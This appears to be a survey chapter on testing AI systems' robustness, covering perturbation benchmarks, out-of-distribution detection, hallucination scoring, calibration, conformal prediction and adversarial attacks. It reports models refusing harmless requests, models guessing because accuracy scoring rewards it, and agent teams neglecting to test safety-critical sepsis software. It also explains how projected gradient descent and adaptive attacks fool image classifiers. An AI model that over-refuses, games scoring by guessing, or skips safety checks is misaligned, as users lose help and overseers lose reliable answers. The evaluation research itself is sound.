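In GSM-Symbolic, released in 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues applied the same idea to arithmetic. They took 100 school word problems from GSM8K, a public test, and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A model that had learned to do the sums rather than just memorised the published ones should do equally well on the new versions. Accuracy fell across 25 language models, and the researchers concluded that the models were not really reasoning.

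Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models. They pointed out that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a hard problem is hard in every version. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, so the original test had changed two things at once. Their statistical model separates these effects:

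ln(odds of a right answer) = b₀ + u + b₁ · variant + b₂ · size

Here u is the difficulty of the original problem, "variant" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and "size" measures how large the numbers are. Without the size term, b₁ differed significantly from zero for only 8 of the 20 models. With it, b₁ remained significant for only four of those eight. The original conclusion was therefore too sweeping, although models without a significant result may still have been affected, since 100 problems are too few to detect a small drop.

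The size of such a drop also depends on which variants the testers keep. *GSM-SEM* (2026) tested 14 models on newly generated versions of the same school problems. The accuracy of xAI's Grok 3 fell by 1.1% on unfiltered variants and by 14.0% under the strictest filter.

### How Humanity's First Exam was built

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined small changes with repeated trials to find out how often leading language models fail at things people find easy. The researchers, who work at Google, started with failures that users had posted on social media, identified 23 basic skills from them, and wrote new questions for each skill. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

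A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be simple, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. This left 321 "seed" questions. The researchers then tried to write four variants of each by renaming things, reordering clauses or altering the picture, again keeping only variants that some model had failed. They succeeded for 315 seeds, each of which forms a family of five prompts with its variants.

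Four people tried each seed using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and got 80.3% right overall. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the seed, and another 115 because of faults such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers. They then removed one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four prompts each. Of these 544 prompts, 316 include an image.

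People's accuracy on the remaining seeds was 90.8%. This figure is inflated because the researchers had already removed the seeds that people found hard. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly.

### Measuring consistency with pass@k and pass^k

Kelly and colleagues gave every prompt to each of 18 models six times. They summarised the results with two measures. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If a model gets c of its n answers right, then

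pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a.

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly in five runs out of six. Its accuracy on one try is 5/6, or 83%. Pass@4, the chance that at least one of four answers is right, is 100%, because only one of the six answers is wrong. Pass^4, the chance that all four are right, is 5/15, or 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four answers from six leave out the wrong one. Pass@4 is the more useful measure for someone who can check several answers and pick the best, while pass^4 is more useful for someone who needs the model to be right every time.

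The researchers score a whole family by multiplying the pass^4 scores of its four prompts, which gives the probability of 16 right answers out of 16. A model that answers each prompt six times, and gets three prompts right every time and the fourth right five times, scores 33% for the family even though 23 of its 24 answers are correct.

### What the 18 models got right and wrong

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. The table shows these five models and three of the others.

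| Model | Right on one try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some of the fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would get 16 out of 16 only 61% of the time. The leading models do better because their mistakes cluster on particular prompts. A person with 90.8% accuracy and random mistakes would get 16 out of 16 about 21% of the time, so the test doesn't show that people are more consistent than the best models.

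Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because nearly every family had at least one success. But one success in 16 attempts at four different questions is a very lenient standard. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times. Asking again and taking the majority answer would not correct those errors.

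The variants were not always equally hard either. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant drew 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. The researchers had checked that it was unambiguous and followed the same logic, so a change they considered superficial led to many more errors.

About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, although only 58% of the prompts contain one. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second one agreed with it in 84% of cases. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. People, unlike the models, did best on the vision problems and worst on mathematics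 and logic.

Refusals counted as failures, since every request was harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, which cost it 4.4 points of consistency.

These scores do not measure how often a model fails in everyday use. The researchers included each prompt because some model had failed it, so error rates on ordinary requests of the same kind are probably lower. Sixteen of the 18 models were released after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, which makes the comparison between them fairer. But newer models may share the weaknesses of earlier ones, which the prompts were chosen to find.

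### Stronger changes and impossible questions

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) made the same kinds of change progressively stronger. The study used 4,473 altered versions of the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic, with seven kinds of change. Six kinds don't change the right answer: paraphrases, typing errors, layout changes, irrelevant sentences, padding, and added instructions that conflict with the task. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the right response is to say so.

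A model's collapse point for each kind of change is the lowest of five levels at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98% on the unaltered problems, so its collapse point was the first level at which it scored below about 78%. Paraphrases and layout changes did not make any of the four models collapse. Irrelevant sentences made GPT-4o mini collapse at the lowest level, and typing errors made Microsoft's Phi-4-mini collapse at the second-lowest.

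All four models collapsed at some level of conflicting instructions, but this may not always have been a failure. A user who adds an instruction to do the sum differently may want the model to follow it, but Golsefid counts only the original answer as correct.

Results were worst on problems with an impossible premise, such as a class of 20 pupils in which 30 wear glasses. Three of the models flagged such premises only 7% to 8% of the time, and typically calculated a number anyway. Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four on the unaltered problems, flagged 47%. The prompt asked for a numerical answer, which may have encouraged models to give one. But with the same prompt they noticed missing information 92% to 95% of the time, so its wording can't be the whole explanation.

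All four models are small or old by late 2026 standards, and the best current ones may do much better. But in about 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, the model still accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle that the researchers had altered.

### A robot that ignored its instructions

A model can also pass a stability test for a bad reason. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems that control simulated robot arms using camera images and a written instruction. ACT, a small system, was trained only on demonstrations of the benchmark's own tasks, while π0.5 is larger and had already learned from web data. The benchmark has 28 tasks and 19 kinds of change, with 200 attempts at each combination.

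When the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, ACT's average success rate fell by only 0.28 percentage points with one arm and 0.57 with two, while π0.5's fell by 19.2 and 24.0 points. ACT's smaller drops may not show that it understood the reworded instructions, because its success rate also barely moved when the researchers deleted the instruction or replaced it with random words or the instruction for a different task.

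Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores language. It can presumably recognise each task from the objects in front of it. The benchmark measures success at the original task, so a robot that keeps stacking cubes after someone tells it to open a drawer counts as successful. To catch this, testers need to include some changes that should alter the robot's behaviour, and check that they do.

A robot that always fails counts as perfectly stable, because changing the task cannot lower its success rate. Even on unaltered tasks, ACT completed only 29% of one-armed tasks and 45% of two-armed ones, and π0.5 completed 21% and 13%. Morgan and colleagues therefore averaged the effects of the changes only over tasks where a system succeeded at least 10% of the time before the changes. They also tested ACT on five tasks with a real robot. Success in simulation accounted for only about half of the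 variation in real success (R² = 0.49), although the relative effects of the changes were more similar between simulation and reality.

### Image detectors after compression

Testers can change a system's surroundings as well as its inputs. Social media platforms resize and compress pictures, which can erase the faint traces that detectors of AI-generated images rely on. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) simulated this processing in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*. On clean images, one detector had an AUC of 0.996, which means that it rated a random fake as more likely to be AI-generated than a random real photograph 99.6% of the time. On the altered images, its AUC was 0.705, and it classified 78% of the fakes as real.

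These figures do not show the effect of processing alone, because the researchers had also added a disturbance, calculated to fool the detector, to a strip of each fake and did not test the processing without it. They also did not use a real platform. The size of the effect is uncertain too, because another table in the paper gives an AUC of 0.938 and a pass rate of 36% for what seems to be the same detector and attack.

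*Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) varies one kind of processing at a time, which separates the effect of each. As JPEG quality fell from 100 to 30, the accuracy of a detector called GAPL dropped from 91.3% to 74.7%, while that of the paper's own detector, CuRe, fell only from 92.8% to 90.4%. GAPL still scored 92.7% on images at half size, so a test of resizing alone would have missed its weakness to compression. *TextRich* (2026) tested a leading detector on pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and also found compression the most damaging of three kinds of processing.

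The same change to an image can improve or worsen detection, depending on how testers set up the detector. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examined a method that compares each image with a reconstruction of it. Heavy compression raised the AUC from 0.740 to 0.762 when one neural network made the comparison, but lowered it from 0.825 to 0.776 when another did.

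### The same model alone and in a team

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents ran on the same Claude model.

One job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both on the test data. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the software caught. The other job was to write a news recommender that would attract many views while avoiding misinformation, goals that also conflicted. Its safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

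| Model | Points lost by the team: sepsis | Points lost by the team: news |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. A developer could not have predicted how the teams would behave from tests of single agents alone, or reliably predicted their behavior on one job from tests on the other.

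The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had an AI read the transcripts of each run. In the sepsis job, agents in teams were less likely to try out the finished software on real data, notice that it missed patients, and fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, and adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This suggests but does not prove that the behaviours caused much of the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them. In the news job, the same adjustment removed only 16% of the gap.

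The study also changed how the teams were organised. Having agents chat as a group and review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification.

A higher safety score is not always better, because software that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis but costs $4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's compromise between safety and cost as their standard. This lets them measure a change in behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the compromise was right. They tested only Claude models.

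### Combinations and changes nobody tried

Changing one thing at a time makes causes easier to find, but it misses failures that need two changes together. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested rewordings of multiple-choice questions with the answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewordings that turned a language model's right answer into a wrong one, 28 did so in only one order and none did so in all four. A tester who used a single order would have found about nine of the 32 on average.

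Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. ImageNet-C's 19 corruptions at five strengths give 95 single changes, 4,275 pairs and more than 120,000 triples. Testers can narrow the search by starting with answers the model only narrowly got right. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, how strongly the model favored the right option over the others before the rewording was a good predictor of whether its answer would flip.

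A wider search still covers only the changes somebody has thought of. Hendrycks and Dietterich listed fog and frost because they knew that cameras are used in those conditions. Kelly and colleagues started from mistakes that users had noticed and found absurd enough to post. Users are unlikely to post a wrong answer that looks right to them, so a test built this way will tend to leave out the errors that are hardest to spot.

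## Tests of whether a system recognises the unfamiliar

A system that detects when an input is unlike its training data can flag it for a person to handle, even if no tester foresaw that kind of input. When the mushroom app is given a species that was not in its training data, testers should count such a warning as correct.

Ordinary classifiers don't warn users when an input is unfamiliar. A classifier with 1,000 categories divides its confidence among them whatever the picture shows, and it can be very confident about a picture that belongs to none of them. Developers therefore add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which checks whether an input is familiar enough for the classifier's answer to be used.

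### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each input x a score S(x), which should be higher for familiar inputs. It accepts x if S(x) is at least a threshold λ and flags x otherwise.

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence in its top category. The network computes a number z_k, called a logit, for each category k, and turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

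The score is the largest p_k. This conversion keeps only the differences between logits. With three categories, logits of 12, 10 and 10 give the first category a probability of 79%, and so do logits of 2, 0 and 0, although the second picture gave much weaker evidence for everything. The energy score keeps the overall level:

S(x) = ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

It is 12.2 for the first picture and 2.2 for the second, so a detector using it could flag only the second.

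Other detectors use the network to turn each image into a long list of numbers that describe its features, then measure how far this list is from the lists of the nearest training images.

Developers often set λ so that the detector accepts 95% of held-out familiar inputs, which requires no unfamiliar ones. The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, or FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts at this setting. "Positive" here means accepted, so a false positive is a missed warning rather than a false alarm. AUROC, the measure called AUC for the image detectors in the previous section, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

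### How many alarms are right

Suppose the mushroom app receives 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show unfamiliar species. Its detector accepts 95% of familiar photographs and 30% of unfamiliar ones.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Unfamiliar | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 9,435 | 565 | 10,000 |

The detector raises 565 alarms, of which only 70 (12%) are correct, and misses 30 unfamiliar photographs. A person who checks every alarm will look at seven familiar mushrooms for each unfamiliar one, and may soon stop checking carefully. If 1,000 of the photographs were unfamiliar, the same detector would raise 1,150 alarms, and 61% would be correct.

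AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on what share of inputs are unfamiliar. Someone who wants to know how much work a detector will create has to estimate that share separately, and it is usually unknown before the system is in use.

### Better classifiers and better detectors

Many researchers assumed that a more accurate classifier would also be better at recognising the unfamiliar. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this with 56 models that shared a design (ResNet-50) and a training set (ImageNet) but differed in training method. They combined each model with each of 21 detectors and used eight sets of unfamiliar images of four kinds. "Near" images show categories that resemble those in ImageNet but are missing from it. "Far" images include textures and wild plants and animals, "extreme" images include handwritten digits, and "synthetic" images imitate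 problems such as a broken sensor.

Detection improved with ordinary accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50. Above that level it declined, but so slightly on average that the two were effectively unrelated. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Most of the less accurate models had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand inputs computed to fool it but somewhat reduces its accuracy, so the improvement may partly reflect that technique. Detectors also differed widely, with SCALE and ReAct getting markedly worse as accuracy rose while others hardly changed.

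Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training methods such as MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. These methods raise accuracy but narrow the range of the network's outputs, so the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. SCALE and ReAct adjust the network's internal signals, and their designers probably developed them on models with standard training, whose signals look different. SCALE still had the best average rank across the 56 models, but its results varied a lot with the training method, so a developer who picked it for its rank could be disappointed.

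The study also compared how well detectors recognise unfamiliar images with how well they recognise the classifier's own mistakes. The table gives AUROC for three detectors. GRAM compares an image's statistics from many layers of the network with those of the training images.

| Detector | Familiar and classified correctly, against unfamiliar | Familiar but misclassified, against unfamiliar | Correct against misclassified |
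|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class confidence | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Distance to training images | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

GRAM separates familiar from unfamiliar images equally well whether or not the classifier gets the familiar ones right, but it is no better than chance at finding the classifier's mistakes. Top-class confidence is good at finding mistakes but often confuses hard familiar images with unfamiliar ones. This might not matter for the mushroom app, since a person should look at the photograph in either case, but it would matter to a developer deciding whether to collect photographs of new species or train the app better on the old ones.

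### The choice of unfamiliar data

The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC in this study, more than any other factor. The pairing of model and detector accounted for 21%, rising to 33% when Krumpl and colleagues left out the near images, which were hard for every detector. The choice of model or detector alone mattered far less than the pairing.

The mix of unfamiliar images in a test can therefore determine which detector scores better, even if the test designer didn't intend it. Suppose two detectors are each set to accept 95% of familiar images. Detector A flags 99% of handwritten digits and 40% of unknown mushroom species, while detector B flags 90% and 60%. In a test with nine digits for every unknown mushroom, A catches 93% of the unfamiliar images and B catches 87%. With the proportions reversed, A catches 46% and B catches 63%. B is the better choice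 for people who use the app, because they photograph mushrooms, but digits are much easier for researchers to obtain. Near images, which are the most relevant for many applications, make up only a quarter of the average in the ResNet-50 study.

Testers may not have suitable unfamiliar data. Detectors are attractive partly because they can work without examples of what they should reject, but many have settings to choose. Krumpl and colleagues chose these using a validation set that included unfamiliar images. A developer who can't predict which unfamiliar inputs a system will receive has no such set, and may get worse results. Theorists have also shown that whether training can produce a reliable detector depends on which unfamiliar inputs it has to reject.

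Most benchmarks also count only new categories as unfamiliar. A familiar mushroom photographed at dusk is unlike the training data too, but ideally the app would still name it. A detector that flags every dusk photograph is useful if the app usually misidentifies them, but otherwise a nuisance. A benchmark that contains only new categories can't show which is the case.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

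A language model is often unfamiliar with a single fact rather than a whole category of input. It can interpret the question but did not learn the answer in training. Testers measure whether it then abstains or makes up an answer, which researchers call hallucination. Some tests use questions with impossible premises, but most abstention tests ask ordinary questions that have a right answer.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that both training and testing encourage models to guess. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday, which follows no pattern. In their simplified mathematical setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model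 will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most popular benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right improves the expected score. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

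Testers can remove this incentive by penalising errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − L(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if

p > L / (1 + L).

If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always improves a system's expected score. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, answering improves the expected score only when the system is more than 50% confident, and with a penalty of 9, only above 90%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of assistants that answer from a collection of documents, uses a penalty of 4, so the threshold is 80%.

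Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it can estimate its chance of being right.

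Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer tests whether it can adapt to instructions. People rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be, so how it behaves without such instructions also matters. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* measures this by penalising wrong answers in the scoring without telling the assistants beforehand.

### Guessing rates in autumn 2026

The best-known test of these habits is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident, and the model has no access to search. Another AI then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in these four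 groups, then

net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

guessing rate = i / (p + i + a)

The second measure, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right.

The current version of the test, 1.1, has 3,000 questions and dates from October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives guessing rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and the older GPT-6 Astra were both at 50%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. In September, on the earlier version of the test, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, a large improvement on its predecessor's 92%.

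A model can have a high guessing rate even when most of its answers are right. The test's leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 with 79% right answers and a net score of 67, the highest of any model. This implies that about 12% of its replies were wrong and that it guessed on about 57% of the questions it didn't get right. The other figures in this table are published scores or are derived from them in the same way, give or take a few points. The last column uses a penalty of 4 instead of the test's 1.

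| Model | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate | Net score | Score with a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 31 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | −4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 40 |

Fable is the best choice if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. Carbon overtakes it once the harm is about three times the good. This comparison may be unfair to Fable, which might have abstained more often if the instructions had stated the larger penalty for wrong answers.

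Guessing rates are also hard to compare because each model's rate covers only the questions it did not get right. These were 21% of the questions for Fable and 52% for Argon, whose share probably includes many easier ones. A low rate can also come from caution alone. A model that never answered would have a guessing rate of zero and a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. It would also get the full 5% that Artificial Analysis (2026) gives for not guessing in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10%.

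Testers also have to decide what counts as abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 two scores that differed by 0.309, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. Most of the gap (0.273) arose because, under one of the scoring methods, a reply counted as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a suitable phrase.

The decision is harder still for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents act when they should and hold back when they should not. In 17.8% of the runs that called for holding back, the agent took no harmful step but mentioned no problem. The benchmark counts this as a failure because a user who gets no explanation does not know what to do next. Counting it as a success would raise Kimi K2.5's score by 24 points, but even then the best of the 17 models would handle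 only 74.7% of the paired tasks correctly.

### Calibration

A model can follow a rule such as "answer only above 80% confidence" if its confidence is accurate. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

If the mushroom app reports 90% confidence for 1,000 photographs, for example, it should be right about roughly 900 of them.

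To be useful, confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as well as calibrated. An app that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence for every photograph is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users pick out the doubtful cases. The last column of the detector table measures whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Developers can correct an overconfident model by dividing all its logits by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. The same constant may not work for data unlike the held-out set. Suppose the accuracy of an app that classifies photographs falls from 90% to 70% at dusk, while its average confidence stays at 90%. The app is then 20 points too confident, and its developers would need labelled dusk photographs to detect the error.

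### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers. The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, 1 − α, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated.

Suppose the app's developers want 90%, so α = 0.1, and have 99 labelled photographs that they did not use in training. For each photograph they compute

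s_i = 1 − (the probability the app gave to the right label).

They sort these 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as a threshold q. For n photographs, the threshold's position in the sorted list is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new photograph, the app returns every label whose score is no higher than q. If the set contains only "edible" or only "poisonous", the app gives that answer. If it contains both or neither, the app abstains.

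If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right label. This guarantee holds however good or bad the app is, but a poor app returns more sets that don't help anyone choose an answer.

The 90% is an average over all photographs. If 5% of the mushrooms photographed are poisonous, an app could leave "poisonous" out of the set for every poisonous mushroom and still include the right label 95% of the time. Developers can prevent this by computing a separate threshold for each label, if they have enough examples of poisonous mushrooms.

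The counting argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the old and new photographs carries no information, so the new one could have been any of the 100. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. At dusk the app may give correct labels lower probabilities, so that 30% of them score above q instead of 10%. The sets then include the correct label only 70% of the time, and the app's output contains no warning of the change.

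In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift, when only the inputs change. Each old photograph gets a weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

which says how much more common that kind of photograph is in use than in the old data. The new threshold is the smallest q for which

Σ w(x_i) over photographs with s_i ≤ q ≥ (1 − α) · [Σ w(x_i) over all old photographs + w(x)],

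where x is the new photograph. If all the weights are equal, this gives the original threshold. Suppose that 90 of the 99 photographs show mushrooms in daylight and nine show them at dusk, while in use half are taken at each time. Each dusk photograph then counts ten times as much as a daylight one. The price is precision, because the 99 weighted photographs carry about as much information as 33 unweighted ones.

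The exact guarantee requires the true weights. Developers usually have to estimate them from unlabelled photographs, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee. Reweighting by inputs also fails under concept shift, because some of the old labels are then wrong and changing their weight doesn't correct them.

Reweighting also requires the old data to include every kind of input that occurs in use. If the 99 include no dusk photographs, there is nothing to give extra weight to. Reweighting can therefore adjust for a change in the mix of familiar inputs, but it gives no protection against inputs that would never appear in the training or calibration data.

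## Computed attacks on image classifiers

The tests described so far use inputs found in the world or altered in ways chosen beforehand. An attacker picks the input that does the most damage, so testing a classifier against attack requires searching for that input. In 2013, teams led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy showed that a computer can do the search. Szegedy's team made accurate neural networks mislabel photographs by changing the images too slightly for people to notice.

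### The set of allowed changes

Testers first decide what the search may change. An image is a list of brightness values, x₁ to x_n, each between 0 and 255. The most common rule lets every value move by at most ε:

S(x) = { x′ : |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i, with every x′_i between 0 and 255 }.

Mathematicians call the largest single change the ℓ∞ norm, so this is an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε. Other rules limit the total size of the changes (ℓ1), the square root of the sum of their squares (ℓ2), or the number of pixels changed (ℓ0). Most research uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, with ε = 8. Papers write this as 8/255 because they rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1.

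The allowed change is small so that the correct label stays the same. A photograph of a frog still shows a frog after every pixel value has changed by 3% of the scale.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the basis of robustness testing in 2017. It needs a loss that rises smoothly as the classifier becomes less sure of the right answer, such as −ln(p), where p is the probability it gives to that answer. The gradient of this loss shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss. Each step is

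x_(t+1) = Π_S( x_t + α · sign(∇L(f(x_t), y)) ).

The search moves every pixel by α in whichever direction raises the loss. Then the projection Π_S pulls back any pixel that has left the allowed set.

Suppose the mushroom app uses only two pixels, with brightness a and b, and labels a photograph "poisonous" if the score 2a − b − 80 is above zero. A photograph of a poisonous mushroom has a = b = 100, so its score is 20. The attacker can lower the score by making the first pixel darker and the second brighter. With ε = 8 and α = 3, the search goes as follows.

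| Step | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 97 | 103 | 11 |
| 2 | 94 | 106 | 2 |
| 3 | 92 | 108 | −4 |

The third step would have taken a to 91 and b to 109, but the projection returned them to 92 and 108. The app now outputs "edible".

Real images give an attacker far more values to change: a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. If they all had equal weight in a score like this one, coordinated changes of 8 would move the score about 55 times (√3,072) as far as random changes of 8 typically do. This is why a classifier can withstand heavy noise and still fail under a computed change that nobody can see.

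When a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the input values, the worst allowed change has an exact formula: every value moves by the full ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses this formula in its analysis. Neural networks have no such formula, because the gradient changes from one input to another. PGD instead searches for the worst input in many small steps, often from several random starting points, and may still miss it.

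### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every allowed change. In the notation of the first section, it is 1 minus the average of W(f, S(x)) over the test images.

An attack can only show that this share is no higher than some figure. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, gives an example with 50 images. The same classifier got 46 right before any attack, 29 (58%) under PGD, and 27 under a stronger version of PGD. Another attack then made it misclassify one more, which left 26 (52%). A further attack might lower the figure again.

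A failed search doesn't show that no harmful input exists. Showing that requires a certificate, a mathematical proof that covers every allowed input, and few classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard have one. One small network on the leaderboard is proved to classify 32.24% of images correctly under any allowed change, and it classified 32.64% correctly when attacked, so its true accuracy under the worst allowed changes lies between those figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

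### Masked gradients

Between 2014 and 2018 researchers published many defences that seemed to stop gradient attacks. Often the defence had only hidden the gradient.

For example, suppose the developers of the two-pixel app add a step that rounds each brightness value to the nearest 5. A very small change to a or b now has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves the starting point. A tester would record a successful defence. But the input with a = 92 and b = 108 rounds to 90 and 110, which gives a score of −10, so the app still answers "edible", by a wider margin than before.

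Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described this problem in 2018. They examined nine defences from a leading conference that year and found that seven relied on masked gradients, which they called obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. One of their methods computes the gradient as if the rounding, or whatever else blocks it, were a smooth function. In the example, this moves a and b in the right directions again.

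### Adaptive attacks

This was an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Cryptographers have likewise assumed since the 19th century that an enemy knows how a cipher works. Carlini and Wagner had already used adaptive attacks in 2017 to get past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

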